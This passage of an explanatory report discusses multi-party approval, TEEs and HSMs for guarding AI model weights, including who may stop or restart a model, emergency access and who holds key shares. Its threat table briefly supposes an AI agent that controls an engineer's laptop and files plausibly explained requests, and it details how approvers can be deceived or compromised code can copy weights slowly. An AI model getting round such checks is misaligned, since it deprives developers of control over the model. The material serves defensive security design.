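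But someone still has to approve the software. A program that runs a model must decrypt the weights, so anyone who can get a harmful program onto the approved list can steal them. Someone must also control the policy that contains this list. Anyone who is allowed to edit the policy can in effect decrypt the model, by Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reasoning.

A key service inside a TEE may have no permanent storage and have to keep its key in encrypted memory, so a power failure would erase the key. The company can keep a backup for recovery, which creates another way to get the key and which someone has to guard, or it can accept that an accident could make the model permanently unreadable.

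Removing routine access is still worthwhile because the remaining decisions come up less often, and reviewers can spend days on them. These decisions are also harder. An approver can compare a destination with a contract in a few minutes, but even a good programmer may miss one harmful line of code among thousands. The scheme would need fewer approvers, with more skill and more time.

### Which check stops which attacker

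TEEs and human approvers protect against different attackers. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* claims protection against an administrator who reads a machine's memory or a thief who takes its disks. It excludes vulnerable software inside the TEE, physical attacks, and an attacker who has compromised whoever administers key release. The table applies this division to the whole procedure.

| Attacker | Check that should stop the theft | What the attacker may still do |
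|---|---|---|
| Outsider with the engineer's stolen session | A new touch of her security key | Infect her laptop and wait for a touch |
| The engineer alone | Both approvers | Deceive them |
| AI agent that controls her laptop | The approvers' separate displays | File a request with her next touch and explain it plausibly |
| The engineer and one approver | The other approver | Count on that person's inattention |
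| Both approvers, without the engineer | Her signature | Trick her into requesting what they want |
| The engineer and both approvers | The destination list and the one-day wait | Use a listed destination where they have an accomplice |
| Administrator of the partner's servers | The TEE and the approved measurement | Attack the chips or switch them off |
| Intruder in the release service | The HSM's own check of the signatures | Delay or block exports |
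| Intruder in the software inside the HSM or TEE | No approval; only the cap on outgoing data | Copy the weights slowly or misuse the model where it is |

When two of the three people collude, the outcome depends mainly on how carefully the third reads the request. If an honest approver refused only about 14 percent of harmful requests, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, the engineer and a corrupt approver would get past him about 86 percent of the time. A better display and less frequent requests should lower that rate, and the one-day wait gives security staff a second chance to catch the theft.

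Compromised software does the most damage where it can decrypt. The release service handles only signed requests and encrypted files, so an intruder there can't redirect the weights without invalidating the signatures. But code inside the HSM or TEE handles unencrypted keys or weights, so an attacker who controls it can ignore the signatures, even if every approver acted correctly. The remaining defenses are the physical cap on how fast data can leave and monitoring from equipment the attacker doesn't control.

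### Stopping and restarting a model

Stopping a model needs a different rule from an export because delay is more dangerous. One trained staff member on duty should be able to pause a model alone. Restarting it should require at least two people to agree, because by then they have time to find out what went wrong.

Requiring several people to approve stopping a model would also restrain only those who follow the rules. NVIDIA points out that whoever operates the machines can always switch them off, block the network or refuse to start the software. A saboteur among the operators could therefore stop the model without approval, and the rule would mostly slow down a worried engineer.

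A false stop can still do serious harm. A hospital may depend on the model, or a security team may be using it to repel an attack, which gives the attacker a reason to provoke a stop. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 people can pause a model and each does so wrongly once in ten years. The company will have two false stops a year, and four hours of outage if each restart takes two hours. Requiring a second person might prevent most of these stops but add 20 minutes to every real one, and an agent that is breaking into another company's systems could do a lot of damage in that time.

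The company can make false stops less harmful by limiting what one person can do. A pause should leave the weights and keys intact, and deleting either should require several people because a restart could not restore them. Restart approvers should always be on call. They should be able to restore only a version that reviewers have already signed, because an attacker might cause an outage and then offer a tampered version as the quickest repair.

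The Weight Custody Manifest instead requires a protected model to regularly renew its permission to run, and to stop and erase its key if the permission lapses. A developer can stop a model in a customer's building by having the key service refuse renewal. If permission must be renewed every hour, a deliberate stop takes effect within an hour, but an hour-long outage at the key service also stops every copy that depends on it. A shorter interval makes deliberate stops faster but accidental ones more likely. Siddique cautions that the reference code alone can't prove that a real machine has erased the key.

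### Emergency access

The approval system may break and block everyone. Engineers call an emergency bypass a breakglass mechanism, after the glass over a fire alarm. Google advises companies to restrict the bypass to the team responsible for keeping services running, monitor each use closely and test it regularly. For one type of system, Google allows emergency access only from specific rooms with extra physical security.

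An AI developer's emergency access should let staff restore a service or stop a model but never export weights, because an export can wait until the approval system works again. Emergency access should still require two people. Google notes that approval by a second person can let staff skip the usual code review and respond quickly to an incident, without giving any of them broad power to act alone.

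During an emergency, an intruder may also be in the company's main accounts, where he can interfere with any approval. AWS lets customers request access to their backups from a separate, clean account, and an approval team decides whether to grant it. This helps only if the approvers can reach the team's portal without using the compromised accounts.

### Lost tokens and departing staff

If every export needs two approvals and only two people can give them, one lost token blocks all exports. AWS therefore recommends requiring fewer approvals than the team has members.

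Replacing a token is riskier than losing one, because whoever registers a new token in an approver's name can vote as that approver. AWS's service had a similar weakness, because an administrator of login accounts could reset an approver's credentials and impersonate them. In February 2026, AWS (2026) began requiring approvers to enter a six-digit code sent to their registered email address, with three attempts allowed, so guessing has a 3 in 1,000,000 chance of success. But the code does not protect against an administrator who can also read the approver's email. A developer should have the other approvers confirm each replacement token in person.

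When an approver leaves, the company should remove them from the list the same day. AWS requires a team to approve changes to its own membership, which prevents an administrator from filling it with accomplices but can also leave the team unable to replace lost members. Suppose a team of four requires three approvals. One member leaves, nobody replaces her, and a second loses his token. The remaining two can't approve a new member.

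Test requests can reveal this problem early. AWS added a way to send them in March 2026, and its *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) recommends running these tests every 90 days to find team members who don't respond. The tests show whether approvers are available, but not whether they would notice a harmful request. To test that, the developer has to plant harmful requests.

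### Changing the rules

Anyone who can rewrite the authorization policy can remove the approvers, so changing it should be harder than exporting a checkpoint. Google warns that such a policy may become one of a company's most security-sensitive configurations. A developer could require four approvals and a week's wait for any change to the approved software, destinations or people. The current approvers must sign the change, because otherwise an attacker could write a new policy that names himself as an approver.

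Siddique similarly argues that valid signatures on a Weight Custody Manifest don't prove it is the right one, so the key service must already have a record of which manifest to trust. The HSM should likewise store the current policy's version number and reject anything older. Without this check, an attacker could reinstate an old, validly signed policy that still listed a former employee.

Thiergart and colleagues warn that chips can't yet prevent an attacker from combining individually authorized operations to extract data. A policy has the same weakness if it lets an engineer read 1 percent of a checkpoint without approval but doesn't count her reads, because 100 reads of different parts would give her the whole file.

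### How much time approval takes

Suppose an AI developer requires two approvers for every privileged action and receives 200 requests a day. If each review takes three minutes, the daily total is 200 × 2 × 3 = 1,200 minutes, or 20 person-hours. Ten approvers would each spend two hours a day reviewing 40 requests. The testers in Anthropic's experiment had almost stopped refusing dangerous commands after about that many requests.

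Many of these requests exist only because the available permissions are too broad. An engineer who wants to know whether a training run has finished may have to ask for full access to the server. The company can instead give her a command that only reports the run's status. Google recommends such narrow interfaces partly because approvers can then be much more confident about what they are authorizing. In Google's example, a program that updates settings on web servers could also shut them down or read their data if it had general access, but a narrow interface only lets it deliver a settings file.

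The next table shows a possible division of the same 200 requests after such changes. (The numbers are invented.)

| Kind of request | Per day | Approvers | Minutes each | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading status reports and ordinary logs | 140 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Changing research systems that hold no weights | 45 | 1 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Changing live instructions or safeguards | 12 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
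| Reaching weights or changing the key policy | 3 | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| Total | 200 | | | 8.25 |

The total time falls by more than half, although approvers spend far longer on the requests that matter. Individual reviews drop from 400 to 75, so ten approvers would handle seven or eight each. The saving depends on the company being right that the first 140 requests are harmless. Logs sometimes contain passwords or data a model has processed, so someone has to check what each narrow command can reveal before taking it off the protected list.

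### Who should hold the shares

A share here means either a piece of a split key or one of the signatures that the HSM requires. NVIDIA's model makes the key-release authority a separate role, which by default doesn't include administering the machines that run the AI model. An outsider could therefore hold a share without being able to read the weights.

Staff are well suited to everyday approvals because they know the projects, answer quickly and can tell when a request makes no sense. But they share an employer, who can order all of them to approve something or dismiss those who refuse. They may also be friends, and Google warns that social pressure can lead to bad approvals.

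Board members are legally responsible for the company and don't report to its managers. They would be useful for approving rare decisions, such as changing the key policy or restarting a model that staff stopped because it was dangerous, although a board may want a profitable model back in service as soon as possible. They are a poor choice for approving exports, since most couldn't judge a technical request without advice from the same staff who made it.

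An outside evaluator has a different employer and may have the technical skill that a board lacks. The internet's root key is a precedent, because the officers who activate it come from organizations independent of its operator. The Weight Custody Manifest also allows a separate custodian to sign the release policy along with the builder. But an evaluator that depends on the developer for income may be reluctant to refuse, and it could go out of business while its signature is still required. Its office would also be another place for a thief to steal a share, although a share that can only block or complete an approval is useless without the others.

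A government can investigate people more thoroughly than a company can, and it has a legitimate interest in keeping dangerous models from foreign spies. Thiergart and colleagues list classified contracts and new legal powers among the ways a government might help with vetting, but they don't suggest that officials hold keys. A government that held a key share could refuse approval for political reasons or press the company to use the model for surveillance. If that government could compel the company's staff to sign, its share would add no independent check.

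The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) went further toward putting control outside the organization that runs a model. The institute and the company Mithril Security built a prototype that lets a custodian lease a model to a borrower it doesn't trust. The borrower runs the model on its own machines but can't read the weights, and the custodian keeps an off-switch that the borrower can't remove. The institute imagined the United States leasing advanced models to its allies this way. The prototype ran on ordinary processors rather than GPUs, and the institute acknowledged that it was too slow for real use and needed protection against hardware attacks. An ally would also have to accept that the United States could switch off a model the ally's hospitals or armed forces relied on.

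The developer can give outsiders a veto over some actions without giving them control. For example, the HSM could require two employees to approve an export, and two employees plus an outside evaluator to approve a change to the key policy. The evaluator could block a bad change but couldn't obtain the weights, even with one employee's help. The developer could name a second evaluator in advance, with its own key, so that the first one's absence doesn't block an urgent security fix.
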